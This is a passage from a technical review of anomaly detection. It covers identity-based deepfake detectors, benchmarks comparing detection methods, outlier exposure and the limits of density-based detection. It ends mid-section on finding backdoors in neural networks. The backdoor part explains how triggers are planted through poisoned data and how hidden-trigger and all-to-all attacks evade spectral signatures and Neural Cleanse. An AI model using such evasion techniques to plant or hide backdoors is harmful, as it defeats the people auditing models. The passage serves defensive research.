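Lip-sync fakes are the hardest to detect because most of the movement in them is Obama's own. To catch 95% of them from single clips, the detector would have to flag half of his genuine clips. Taking the median score over a longer segment helps a great deal, although the near-perfect values in that column come from only 12 segments of face swaps and 20 of puppet-style fakes. For the other four politicians, the AUROC on face-swap clips ranged from 0.90 for Trump to 0.98 for Warren.

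As with intrusions, whether such false positive rates are tolerable depends on how common fakes are. If a newsroom checked only suspicious clips and half of them were face swaps, 83% of the clips the detector flagged would be face swaps. If a video platform scanned every clip and one in a thousand was a face swap, 0.5% of the flagged clips would be face swaps.

### Are random people the wrong negative class?

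Agarwal and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier trained to separate Obama from other people would fail to catch deepfakes of him, although videos of other people are plentiful and training would require no fakes. They plotted the 190 correlations of each clip on a two-dimensional map, where Obama's clips formed one group and those of random people another. A boundary between these groups would leave almost all the deepfakes on Obama's side, because the classifier would learn what distinguishes Obama from a stranger, and a good fake differs from him in other ways. Fakes of Obama would make better negative examples, but a builder would need a broad collection of them, and the techniques for making them keep changing.

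The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. That evidence comes from the map, not from a trained classifier, and the only fakes on the map are lip-sync fakes, which preserve more of Obama's real behavior than any other kind.

The team also used random people to tune the method, choosing the support vector machine settings that best separated each politician from a sample of them. To find better features, the team added correlations one at a time, keeping whichever most improved accuracy on a tenth of the clips of random people, impersonators and all three types of deepfake. With the best 29 features, the AUROC on lip-sync clips rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Because the team had used lip-sync fakes to choose those features, the 0.95 does not measure how well the detector catches a novel type of fake.

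In *You're not acting like yourself*, Libourel and Dugelay of EURECOM in France trained the kind of classifier that the 2019 argument rules out. They built detectors for Obama, Trump and the former French minister Najat Vallaud-Belkacem. Their features come from LIA, a program that generates reenactments. Part of LIA encodes a face's pose and expression largely separately from its appearance. A neural network takes eight seconds of these codes and classifies the movement as the politician's or someone else's. It is trained without deepfakes, using real videos of other people as negative examples.

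These detectors had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99 in separating each politician from unfamiliar people, and 0.91 to 0.94 in separating authentic videos from deepfakes. Deepfakes were harder to detect than unfamiliar people, as the 2019 argument predicts, but the classifier still worked fairly well on them. This is probably because the movement in a face swap belongs to someone else, so videos of other people are fair examples of it. The AUROC was 0.98 on face swaps of Obama and 0.88 on reenactments, which animate a single portrait and keep more of the politician's own expression.

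The choice of features also mattered. When Libourel and Dugelay removed the component of LIA that separates movement from appearance, the AUROC fell by 0.06 to 0.07 because the network began to rely on the politician's appearance, which a deepfake copies. They did not test lip-sync fakes, for which the argument against using random people is strongest.

### A genuine speaker in an unfamiliar setting

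Harmless but unfamiliar behavior is as much a problem here as in computer networks. The Obama detector learned from his weekly addresses. *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports that its average AUROC over all types of fake and impostor fell from 0.96 to 0.91 when the authentic test videos were other speeches to the camera, such as the announcement of Osama bin Laden's death. With interviews, in which he looked at the interviewer or paused and gazed downward, it fell to 0.61. Adding interviews to the training data raised it only to 0.82. These two experiments used the 29 selected features, so even features chosen with the help of fakes did not carry over to a new setting.

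Detection was also worse on shorter clips. The average AUROC was 0.80 for two-second clips and 0.98 for twenty-second clips. Heavier video compression made almost no difference, since the tracker measures coarse movements rather than fine image details.

Boháček and Farid built a detector for the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and tried to make it cover more settings. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia's invasion, a crude deepfake had appeared in which he seemed to surrender. They gathered 506 minutes of authentic video: 91 of public addresses, 207 of press briefings, 47 from a bunker and 161 of Zelenskyy in an armchair. They added 12 gesture measurements to the 20 facial ones, recording the horizontal and vertical positions of both shoulders, elbows and wrists. Pairing the 32 measurements gives 496 correlations, 240 of which link the face or head to the arms. Several of the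 most informative correlations were between Zelenskyy's nodding and the height of his elbows and wrists.

| Share of 10-second clips classified correctly | Face only | Gestures only | Face and gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic Zelenskyy | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.1% |
| Seven other leaders | 91.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 17.4% | 12.1% | 94.9% |
| The surrender deepfake | 83.9% | 33.3% | 100% |

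Neither set of features alone catches even a fifth of the lip-sync fakes, so the combined detector's improvement on them is striking. Only the combined detector uses correlations between the face and arms. But the lip-sync evidence consists of three commissioned videos totaling two minutes, and the surrender video lasts one minute. Most of the testing used videos of other leaders in place of deepfakes, on the theory that a fake carries an impostor's mannerisms.

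The false positive rate of 2.9% is probably optimistic too. Boháček and Farid divided overlapping clips at random between training and testing, so a test clip could share footage with a training clip, and all four settings appeared in both sets. A stricter test would use a setting absent from the training clips. They acknowledge that mannerisms depend on context and may not carry over from a formal address to an unscripted interview. They also acknowledge that the method needs hours of footage of each person, which makes it practical for a few world leaders but not many other people. A later version of the work, *Protecting world leaders against deep fakes using facial, gestural, and vocal mannerisms*, adds the speaker's voice.

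### Learning identity from many people

Other researchers avoid the need for hours of footage by training a neural network on thousands of people to tell individuals apart. The network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists more similar for clips of the same person and less similar for clips of different people. To protect someone new, an operator supplies a few authentic reference videos. The detector flags a suspicious video if its numbers are too far from those of the reference videos.

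*ID-Reveal* (Cozzolino, Rössler and colleagues, 2020) applied this to facial movement. It fits a three-dimensional face model to every frame, reducing the face to 62 numbers for shape, expression and pose, and a network then looks for patterns in these numbers over about two seconds. A network trained only to recognize people might rely on the shape of the face and ignore how it moves. To discourage this, a second network is trained to combine one person's facial shape with another's expressions so that the main network accepts the result as the first person. The main network learns to reject these imitations. Training therefore uses no fake videos, but it does use fakes generated as face-model numbers.

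*Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection* (Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues, 2022) added the voice. Its detector, POI-Forensics, compares each three-second segment of a video with the closest segment in about ten reference videos. It then checks whether the match is unusually poor compared with how well the reference videos match one another. The operator can set a threshold for any false positive rate without using any fakes, by assuming that these scores follow a Gaussian distribution. The experiments used a target of 10%. A much lower target would rely heavily on the Gaussian assumption, because about a hundred reference segments contain very little information about the rarest scores.

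POI-Forensics relied mostly on the voice. At a false positive rate of 10%, it caught 96% of fakes with a false face and a false voice, and 95% of those with an altered face and another person's voice. When the face was altered but the voice matched the person, it caught 37%. The cloned voices came from a tool published in 2018, so the results don't show how well the detector would do against better clones.

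*CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) compares facial appearance instead of movement. It flattens each face into a standard map, so that a given point always shows the same part of the face. Variety in the reference videos improved detection, and on one dataset, using ten reference videos instead of one raised the AUROC by 0.11. The evaluation excluded lip-sync fakes because they leave the identity cues in the rest of the face unchanged. *MOTIF* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a face model, as ID-Reveal does, and adds a separate network for lip movement.

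All of these systems train without fake videos, but other people and fakes influence them in different places:

| Detector | Footage of the protected person | Use of other people's real videos | Use of fakes before final testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues, 2019 | 2 to 13 hours | Tuning the support vector machine | Choosing the 29 features |
| Boháček and Farid | Over 8 hours | Probably tuning | Probably tuning |
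| Libourel and Dugelay | 1.5 to 5 hours | Negative examples in training | None in training |
| ID-Reveal | A few reference videos | Training, on 5,120 people | Setting the threshold, on 4 real and 4 fake videos |
| POI-Forensics | About 10 short videos | Training, on 4,608 people | Comparing designs |
| MOTIF | A set of reference videos | Training, on thousands of people | Choosing features |

The entry for Boháček and Farid is uncertain because they tuned on a training set whose description includes the impostors and deepfakes. For POI-Forensics and MOTIF, the fakes that guided design choices came from datasets also used in the final tests. The effect is probably small in MOTIF, where the candidate feature sets differed by less than 0.02 in AUROC. Still, few of these results come from detectors built without looking at any fakes.

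ID-Reveal and POI-Forensics use other people's videos more safely than a classifier trained to distinguish Obama from other people would. Their networks must tell thousands of people apart, so they cannot rely on only the few features that make one politician unusual.

### Comparison with detectors trained on fakes

In 2019 and 2020, detectors trained on known fakes handled unfamiliar ones badly. The Deepfake Detection Challenge gave 2,116 teams more than 100,000 fake videos to learn from. According to Boháček and Farid, the winning detector correctly classified only 65% of 4,000 unseen videos, half of which were fake.

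To compare the two strategies directly, Cozzolino and colleagues trained eight detectors on the challenge's data, mostly face swaps, and tested them against ID-Reveal on another dataset. On face swaps, four of the eight were more accurate than ID-Reveal, and the best reached 92% against its 85%. On reenactments, ID-Reveal was 76% accurate, while the eight ranged from 52% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%. The other detectors also did very well on reenactments when their training data included the same kinds.

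Part of this failure was due to calibration. The challenge winner had an accuracy of 56% on reenactments but an AUROC of 0.77, so a different threshold would have made it more accurate. After heavy compression like that used by social networks, its AUROC fell to 0.47, too low for any threshold to help, compared with 0.90 for ID-Reveal.

Detectors trained on fakes do better in newer tests, as long as the video is sharp. Affatato and colleagues compared MOTIF with six other detectors on four datasets, including DeepSpeak, which contains the output of recent generators such as LivePortrait and LatentSync. The first four detectors in the table learned from older fakes, and the other three from real videos only.

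| AUROC | Four datasets, original quality | Four datasets, compressed | DeepSpeak, original quality | DeepSpeak, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipForensics | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| RealForensics | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| FTCN | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Challenge winner | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| MOTIF | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| ID-Reveal | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
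| POI-Forensics, video only | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

LipForensics did best on sharp video even though it was trained on a collection of fakes published in 2019. Its network learned to read lips before it learned to recognize fakes, which may have led it to rely more on how mouths move and less on the traces of any one generator. A detector trained on known attacks can thus catch new ones if its features suit them. Compression removed most of this advantage, and MOTIF then led by a wide margin. POI-Forensics had outperformed detectors trained on fakes in its own evaluation, but there it could also use the voice.

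Deepfakes that circulate online are harder to detect than those in research datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) presents 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people encountered in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUROC of open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on earlier benchmarks. A drop of that size reduces a nearly perfect detector to chance. Commercial detectors and models further trained on the new benchmark did better, but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts.

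Some of the gap came from poor tuning. In the initial evaluation, three retrained open-source models scored 61% to 69% accuracy and the best commercial detector scored 82%. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised one of the three to 81% by choosing better training settings. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that no commercial system reached 90% and describes newer benchmarks with similar results. In one, simple changes to the quality of the material defeated most open-source detectors. In another, the accuracy of leading detectors fell toward chance on images that had fooled people.

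These benchmarks report results for general detectors, so they do not settle which strategy works better on circulating fakes. Using an identity-based detector would require knowing who each video is supposed to show and having reference footage of that person. The surrender video of Zelenskyy is the only circulating fake in the person-specific experiments described above.

### Generators that reproduce mannerisms

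Identity-based detection works only while fakes get something about the person wrong. POI-Forensics assumes that any manipulation, however accurate, will disturb some characteristic feature. Agarwal wrote more cautiously in 2021 of cues that generators could not yet synthesize well. Detectors have lost such a cue before. People in early face swaps rarely blinked, because the training photographs seldom showed closed eyes. Soon after researchers published a detector based on this, newer fakes blinked normally.

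Generators could learn to reproduce mannerisms too, since the public footage used to model a politician is also available for training a generator. If a generator reproduced the way Obama's smiles and nods coincide, its clips would fall inside the boundary that the support vector machine draws around his real ones. Tightening the boundary would then mainly produce more false alarms. Lip-sync fakes already come close to this because they keep most of the real person's mannerisms. On DeepSpeak's lip-sync fakes, the video-only version of POI-Forensics had an AUROC of 0.43, below chance.

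Newer generators have not yet defeated the approach as a whole. On sharp DeepSpeak videos, MOTIF had an AUROC of 0.99 for face swaps, 0.88 for reenactments and 0.87 for lip-sync fakes. These results show that better image quality alone does not fool an identity-based detector. But the movement in these fakes comes from another performer or from a soundtrack, so the results do not cover a generator that had learned the target's own habits of movement.

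MOTIF might work better than the 2019 method against such a generator, because it depends less on mannerisms. When Affatato and colleagues gave it only the numbers for facial shape, its AUROC was 0.904, compared with 0.906 when it also had expression and head pose. Expression and pose without shape gave 0.897. Averaging the numbers over a clip, which removes all movement, lowered AUROC by at most 0.016. The software fits each frame independently, so the shape numbers probably absorb some expression. Still, much of the signal seems to come from the face having slightly the wrong shape. MOTIF might therefore still catch a generator that copied mannerisms but not geometry, though one that got the geometry right could make it less accurate without copying any mannerisms.

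Gestures may also offer some protection. In 2022, Boháček and Farid expected the combination of face and hands to stay reliable for "at least a few years", because generators focused on faces and voices, and realistic hands were hard to synthesize. A direct test today would be to train a generator on several hours of one politician's footage, including gestures, and measure how many of its videos each kind of detector catches at a fixed false positive rate.

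## Anomaly detectors compared across many datasets

The intrusion and deepfake experiments each used one kind of data, so their results may depend on peculiarities of network traffic or faces. General benchmarks run many detectors on data from many fields. Most include *unsupervised* methods, which learn from unlabeled data that may contain some anomalies, whereas the trusted set of a one-class detector should contain none. *Semi-supervised* methods also receive labels for some anomalies, and *supervised* methods are ordinary classifiers.

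### How far a few labels go

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 14 unsupervised, 7 semi-supervised and 9 supervised algorithms on 57 datasets. These included records of fraud, disease and network attacks, along with images and text that a pretrained network had converted into lists of numbers. The team trained the algorithms on 70% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

No unsupervised algorithm was significantly better than the others. Labels made a clearer difference:

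| Share of training anomalies with labels | Median AUROC, semi-supervised | Median AUROC, supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 5% | 0.81 | 0.73 |

Most semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised method with labels for only 1% of the anomalies, while most supervised methods needed 10%. *ICLAD* (2026), which uses the same collection, lists 534 anomalies in one thyroid dataset, so 1% of the anomalies in the training data is only about four. It also reports that almost all the semi-supervised methods it tested improved significantly as the share of labels grew.

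These results provide little evidence about novel failures, because the labeled anomalies and the test anomalies came from the same mixture of types. In the image datasets, one class of picture counted as normal and all the others as anomalies, in both training and testing. With only four labels, some types may have gone unlabeled by chance, but Han and colleagues did not deliberately hold any out.

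They also tested the methods on flawed data. When they copied every anomaly until it appeared six times, the median AUROC of the unsupervised methods fell by 16%, while that of methods with labels hardly changed. Unsupervised methods rely on anomalies being rare, so an attack that occurs often enough begins to look normal. When they added irrelevant features, supervised methods lost at most 5% and the others up to 10%. A detector can learn from labels which features to ignore, as the linear classifier did in 100 dimensions.

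### Four kinds of artificial anomaly

Real datasets mix different kinds of anomaly, so Han and colleagues also modeled the normal data in each dataset and generated anomalies of four kinds:

- *Local* anomalies come from the same clusters as the normal data but with five times the variance.
- *Global* anomalies are spread evenly over a box slightly larger than the range of the data.
- *Dependency* anomalies have ordinary values in each feature but lack the normal relationships between features.
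- *Clustered* anomalies form groups of their own, away from the normal data.

On local, global and dependency anomalies, the best unsupervised method beat most of the methods that used labels. For local anomalies, that method was Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a case with the density around its neighbors. Only one method with labels beat it, and only when more than half of the training anomalies were labeled. Han and colleagues suggest that local anomalies differ so much from one another that a few examples cannot represent the rest. Methods with labels did better on clustered anomalies, which resemble one another.

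The best unsupervised method depended on the kind of anomaly, and Local Outlier Factor did poorly on clustered anomalies. An operator would have to know what kind to expect before choosing a method. This is also knowledge about attacks, although it doesn't include labeled examples.

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026), a newer benchmark for measurements over time, similarly reports that no type of method was accurate on every type of anomaly. The methods it classes as semi-supervised, which in this field usually means trained on anomaly-free data, were generally more precise on subtle anomalies. KMAD, an unsupervised method, was more robust on network events that affected the whole system.

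### When labels make other anomalies harder to detect

Training a detector on labeled examples of one kind of anomaly can make it worse at detecting another. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions that were also given labeled anomalies. In one pair, the detector trained only on normal data was Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to map normal examples close to a central point and scores a new case by its distance from that point. Its counterpart, Deep SAD, also trains the network to map labeled anomalies away from the center.

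In one experiment, Ye and colleagues used 6,000 small pictures of tops as the normal data and 600 pictures of other clothing as the labeled anomalies. They calibrated every detector to a false positive rate of 5% and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Share caught at an FPR of 5% | No labels (Deep SVDD) | Shirts labeled | Sneakers labeled | Both labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
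| Pullovers | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coats | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dresses | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bags | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boots | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandals | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneakers | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

With shirts labeled, the detector caught far more pullovers and coats but missed most of the boots it had caught before. The average true-positive rate over the eight unlabeled types barely changed, from 38% to 40%. Labeling sneakers did almost no harm. With both shirts and sneakers labeled, the average for the other seven types rose from 35% to 66%, but the rate for trousers fell to the false-positive rate.

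Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the labeled anomalies resemble normal data. Shirts look much like tops, so the network must change its scores a lot to separate them. The network probably gives more weight to features that distinguish shirts from tops and less to those that made boots stand out. Sneakers already look very different from tops, so learning to flag them changes the other scores less.

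The threshold matters as well. Suppose that normal scores follow a Gaussian with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and that the scores of boots follow one with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. At an FPR of 5%, the share of boots caught is

TPR = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀ − 1.645σ₀) / σ₁),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Labels for shirts can therefore reduce detection of boots by lowering the scores of boots, or by spreading out normal scores, which raises the threshold. For example, if μ₀ = 0, μ₁ = 3 and both standard deviations are 1, the detector catches 91% of boots. If σ₀ doubles and nothing else changes, it catches 39%. An operator needs examples of boots to measure this loss, and a novel failure provides none in advance.

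The effect also appeared with attacks on cellular radio frequencies. Labels for one narrowband attack raised the true positive rate from almost zero to 99% on that attack and 93% on a similar one, but lowered it from 99% to 38% and 50% on two wideband attacks. Labels for a wideband attack caused no such drop, but at least 94% of the narrowband attacks still went undetected.

### Benchmarks that hold out anomaly types

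*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extended ADBench to 36 algorithms and 61 datasets and added tests on held-out anomaly types. Its main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR), which is roughly the share of alarms that are real, averaged over all detection rates. A random detector's AUCPR equals the share of anomalies in the data.

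When labeled anomalies came from the same mixture as the test anomalies, specialized methods did best only when labels were scarce. On tables of numerical data with 1% of anomalies labeled, a specialized detector called DevNet had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUCPR) of 0.555, compared with 0.521 for CatBoost, a general classifier that combines many decision trees. The median for unsupervised methods was 0.365. With every training anomaly labeled, CatBoost reached 0.883 and DevNet 0.722.

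For the held-out test, the team used datasets with several types of anomaly, such as different defects in metal nuts. They labeled examples of some types and varied the share of test anomalies that came from the other, held-out types. In one setting, the labeled types were far from normal data and the held-out types were close to it. DevNet and similar methods performed best when the test contained only labeled types, but their performance dropped sharply as the share of held-out types grew. On the metal nuts, DevNet gave defects of held-out types scores near zero.

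CatBoost and *tabular foundation models* lost less. The latter are networks pretrained for tabular data in general. They read labeled examples as part of their input and classify new cases without further training. Both kinds of model remained competitive even when nearly all the test anomalies were of held-out types. Yao and colleagues think that pretraining, or combining many trees, helps these models learn patterns that are not specific to one type of anomaly.

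Methods that learn to reconstruct normal data were the most stable, because they depend little on which anomalies are labeled. But they were usually no better than the unsupervised baselines, and one of them raised too many false alarms on the metal nuts. They improved with the share of held-out types only when those types were far from normal data. This resembles Zaro's results on network attacks, where a random forest lost much of its accuracy on unseen families but still caught more of them than the one-class detectors did.

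### Outlier exposure

Training a detector on a few labeled anomalies may bias it toward anomalies of the same kind. Outlier exposure tries to avoid this by training on a very varied collection of unrelated data as stand-ins for anomalies. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) compares the two approaches on images of colored digits. A classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.98, while one trained on a subset of the real anomalies had 0.75.

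Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, began with networks that sort images into classes such as cats and trucks. If no class gets a high probability, the image is probably foreign. The difficulty is that networks often assign high probabilities to foreign images too. Outlier exposure therefore adds a second term to the quantity that training minimizes:

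average loss on normal data + λ × average loss on outliers

The loss on outliers is smallest when the network gives every class equal probability. This loss had a weight λ of 0.5 for images. Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers from large collections of web images and tested on other datasets, using the same settings for all of them.

| Normal data | FPR at a TPR of 95%, before | FPR at a TPR of 95%, after |
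|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| 100 classes of object (CIFAR-100) | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| 200 classes of object (Tiny ImageNet) | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Photographs of places (Places365) | 63.5% | 28.2% |

The outliers do not have to resemble the anomalies in the test. A network that classified house numbers became better at flagging emojis after exposure to photographs of natural scenes. Variety matters more than quantity, though its benefit levels off. Using 30 classes of outlier instead of 10 raised one detector's AUCPR from 0.785 to 0.851, but using 50 raised it only to 0.853. Many experiments used about 1% of a collection of 80 million images, and cutting the sample to 50,000 images barely worsened detection.

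Training on artificial outliers was less useful for detecting other kinds of anomalies than training on real ones. A network trained with noisy versions of normal images as outliers learned to recognize the noise but became no better at detecting anything else. Outliers from an image generator also helped much less than real pictures. In experiments on text, outliers worked better after they were modified to look more like the normal data, since the network could otherwise separate the two by superficial cues.

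Most of the test anomalies were ordinary images from other datasets, and the web collections probably contained similar scenes. The tests therefore show that outlier exposure helps a detector recognize unfamiliar subjects. They provide less evidence about whether it helps detect attacks designed to look normal.

### Foreign images with high likelihood

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and many such models can assign a likelihood to a new image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that detecting anomalies by flagging low-likelihood images can fail completely. They trained a model called Glow on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 and tested it on new images from the same dataset and on house numbers.

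The model, which was trained on CIFAR-10, used an average of 3.46 bits per color value to encode new CIFAR-10 images but only 2.39 to encode the house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 color values in each image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, which makes a typical house-number image roughly 10⁹⁹⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other types of generative model behaved similarly, and averaging five copies of Glow did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers gave lower likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

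Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to variance. House numbers have roughly the same average colors as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference in their average log-likelihoods is approximately

½ Tr(H(Σ_foreign − Σ_normal)),

where the Σs are covariance matrices, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log-likelihood at the mean, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak the log-likelihood curves downward, so data with less variance score higher. For a simplified version of Glow, this approximation predicts that house numbers will score higher whatever values training gives the model's parameters. As the explanation implies, making images grayer raised their likelihood.

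A Gaussian model can also assign higher density to foreign data than to the normal data it describes. Suppose normal data have 3,072 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and foreign data have the same mean but variance 0.8. The foreign data's average log-density under the model is higher by 3,072 × 0.2 / 2, or about 307, because they lie closer to the center, where density is highest but normal data almost never fall.

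Hendrycks and colleagues tested how well another generative model, PixelCNN++, detects anomalies. After training on CIFAR-10, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.16, far below chance. Outlier exposure raised the AUROC to 0.76, but catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 87% of the normal images.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

One response is to flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. This *typicality test* would catch foreign data that score far above normal data. But Le Lan and Dinh show that its results, like those of ordinary density detection, depend on how the data are recorded, even if the density model is perfect.

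One example is an image in which almost all pixels are close to black, about one in 1,000 is white, and one in 10,000 is a slightly lighter shade of black. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual and hardly notice the lighter black ones, but a density detector flags the lighter black ones first. The amounts of red, green and blue in a pixel place it in a three-dimensional space. The near-black pixels fill a cube 10 units wide, with a volume of 1,000, so their density is about 1/1,000. The white pixels have about the same density because they are rarer but fill a cube with a volume of only 1. The lighter black pixels also fill a cube with a volume of 1, so their density is 1/10,000.

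A change of variables would alter this, because it divides each density by the factor by which it stretches volume. Suppose a new scale stretches the interval from 255 to 256 tenfold in each of the three colors. The white pixels then fill a volume of 1,000 and their density falls to about one in a million, so the detector flags them first, even though the image has not changed.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that an invertible change of coordinates can make density rank points in almost any order. If the data have density p(x), and s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, then stretching one coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x) at each point divides the density by that factor, which leaves s(x). Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution, such as a Gaussian, doesn't help either. In two or more dimensions, for any pair of normal and anomalous points, some invertible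 map swaps their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

Scales constructed to mislead a detector are worst cases, because engineers rarely choose a scale for that purpose. But camera settings and image processing also transform the data, and nobody chooses them to give anomalies a low density. Le Lan and Dinh recommend comparing the density of normal data with an explicit background density, which requires the builder to state a guess about how anomalies are distributed.

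### What normal examples alone can teach

Theorists have also asked when a detector can learn from normal examples at all. In this task, called *out-of-distribution detection*, a detector trained on one distribution must recognize cases from another that it has never seen. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, derive a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy. Roughly, a single rule must be able to achieve the lowest possible error on normal and foreign cases at the same time. If the two overlap, reducing one kind of error may increase the other, and a detector cannot learn the best trade-off from normal examples. Fang and colleagues prove several impossibility theorems but note that some of their assumptions may not hold in practice.

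One might expect detection to become learnable once normal and foreign cases never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that this is not enough, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. However many normal examples a detector has seen, foreign cases could still lie in the gaps between them. Further assumptions make the problem learnable, in some cases with a number of examples that can be stated in advance:

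| Assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and foreign regions do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the size of the normal region has a known limit |
| They do not overlap, and either the normal or the foreign density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the size of the normal region has a known limit |
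| They do not overlap, and the normal region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No |

If foreign cases always lie more than a distance τ from normal ones, a simple detector can accept every point within τ of a normal example and flag everything else. It never misses a foreign case, and its false alarms become rarer as examples fill in the normal region. But the number of examples needed to cover that region can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee may be of little use for raw images.

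Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors often work in practice because real data and popular benchmarks have favorable properties of this kind. A deliberate attacker may close the gap between normal and anomalous behavior by imitating normal behavior.

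## Finding backdoors in neural networks

A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that someone plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a traffic sign classifier that labels ordinary stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit sign. An attacker can create such a backdoor by adding altered examples to the training data or by changing the weights of a finished model. Tests on ordinary inputs don't reveal the backdoor, because the model behaves normally on them.

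Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model know exactly which inputs should raise an alarm, so backdoors are convenient for comparing detectors. These include detectors for mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), which flags an output when the internal process that produced it differs from the model's normal one.

A defender can search the training data for poisoned examples, examine a finished model for signs of a backdoor, or check each input for a trigger while the model is in use. Each task has a well-known early method that needs no examples of attacks but works only against a certain kind of attack.

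### Spectral signatures, Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search the training data. In one of their attacks, someone adds pictures of planes that contain an odd-colored pixel and carry the label "bird". A network trained on this data learns to call any picture with that pixel a bird. The pixel alone is enough to predict the label, so training tends to amplify it in the network's later layers. The method makes use of this as follows:

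1. Train a network on the suspect data. For each label, record the activations of a late layer for every image with that label.
2. Subtract the average and find the direction in which these activations vary most.
3. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along this direction.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images expected, and train a new network on the rest.

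CIFAR-10, a dataset of animal and vehicle images, has 5,000 training images per class, and 250 poisoned images were enough to make a network misclassify about 90% of test images with the trigger. Removing the highest-scoring images often eliminated every poisoned image, and a network retrained on the remaining images then did about as well on triggered images as one trained on clean data.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the poisoned images lie far enough from the clean ones. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group's activations in any direction. The proof requires the squared distance between the two groups' average activations to be at least 6σ²/ε, so the averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the images are poisoned and about 24σ apart if 1% are. The constant in the proof is loose, so the method may work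 at shorter distances, but a smaller group of poisoned examples is harder to find. A small group can still be enough for a successful attack. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports attacks on models of computer code that always succeeded with only 1% of the data poisoned.

An attacker can also reduce the distance between the activations of poisoned and clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images whose activations lie among those of the class they join. In the paper's test of spectral signatures, 100 of the 800 images in a class were poisoned, and the detector could flag 135. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of the poisoned images in its best case.

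*Neural Cleanse*, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, tests a trained model for backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, the patch is probably a trigger. The method uses the other classes as its baseline for normal behavior, so it doesn't need a second model for comparison.

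Neural Cleanse works only if one small trigger sends all images to a single class. In an *all-to-all* attack, the trigger shifts each image to the next class, so the model classifies a 3 with the trigger as a 4. No class has an unusually small patch that sends all images to it. When Xu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on models of handwritten digits, its AUROC was 0.92 for ordinary patch backdoors and 0.51 for all-to-all ones.

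Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, check inputs while the model is running. Their detector blends each incoming image with 100 random clean images, one at a time, and gives the blends to the model. An 8 with another digit on top of it usually leaves the model unsure. If the 8 carries a trigger, the model keeps choosing the attacker's class with great confidence. The detector measures this with the entropy of the model's output,

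H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ,

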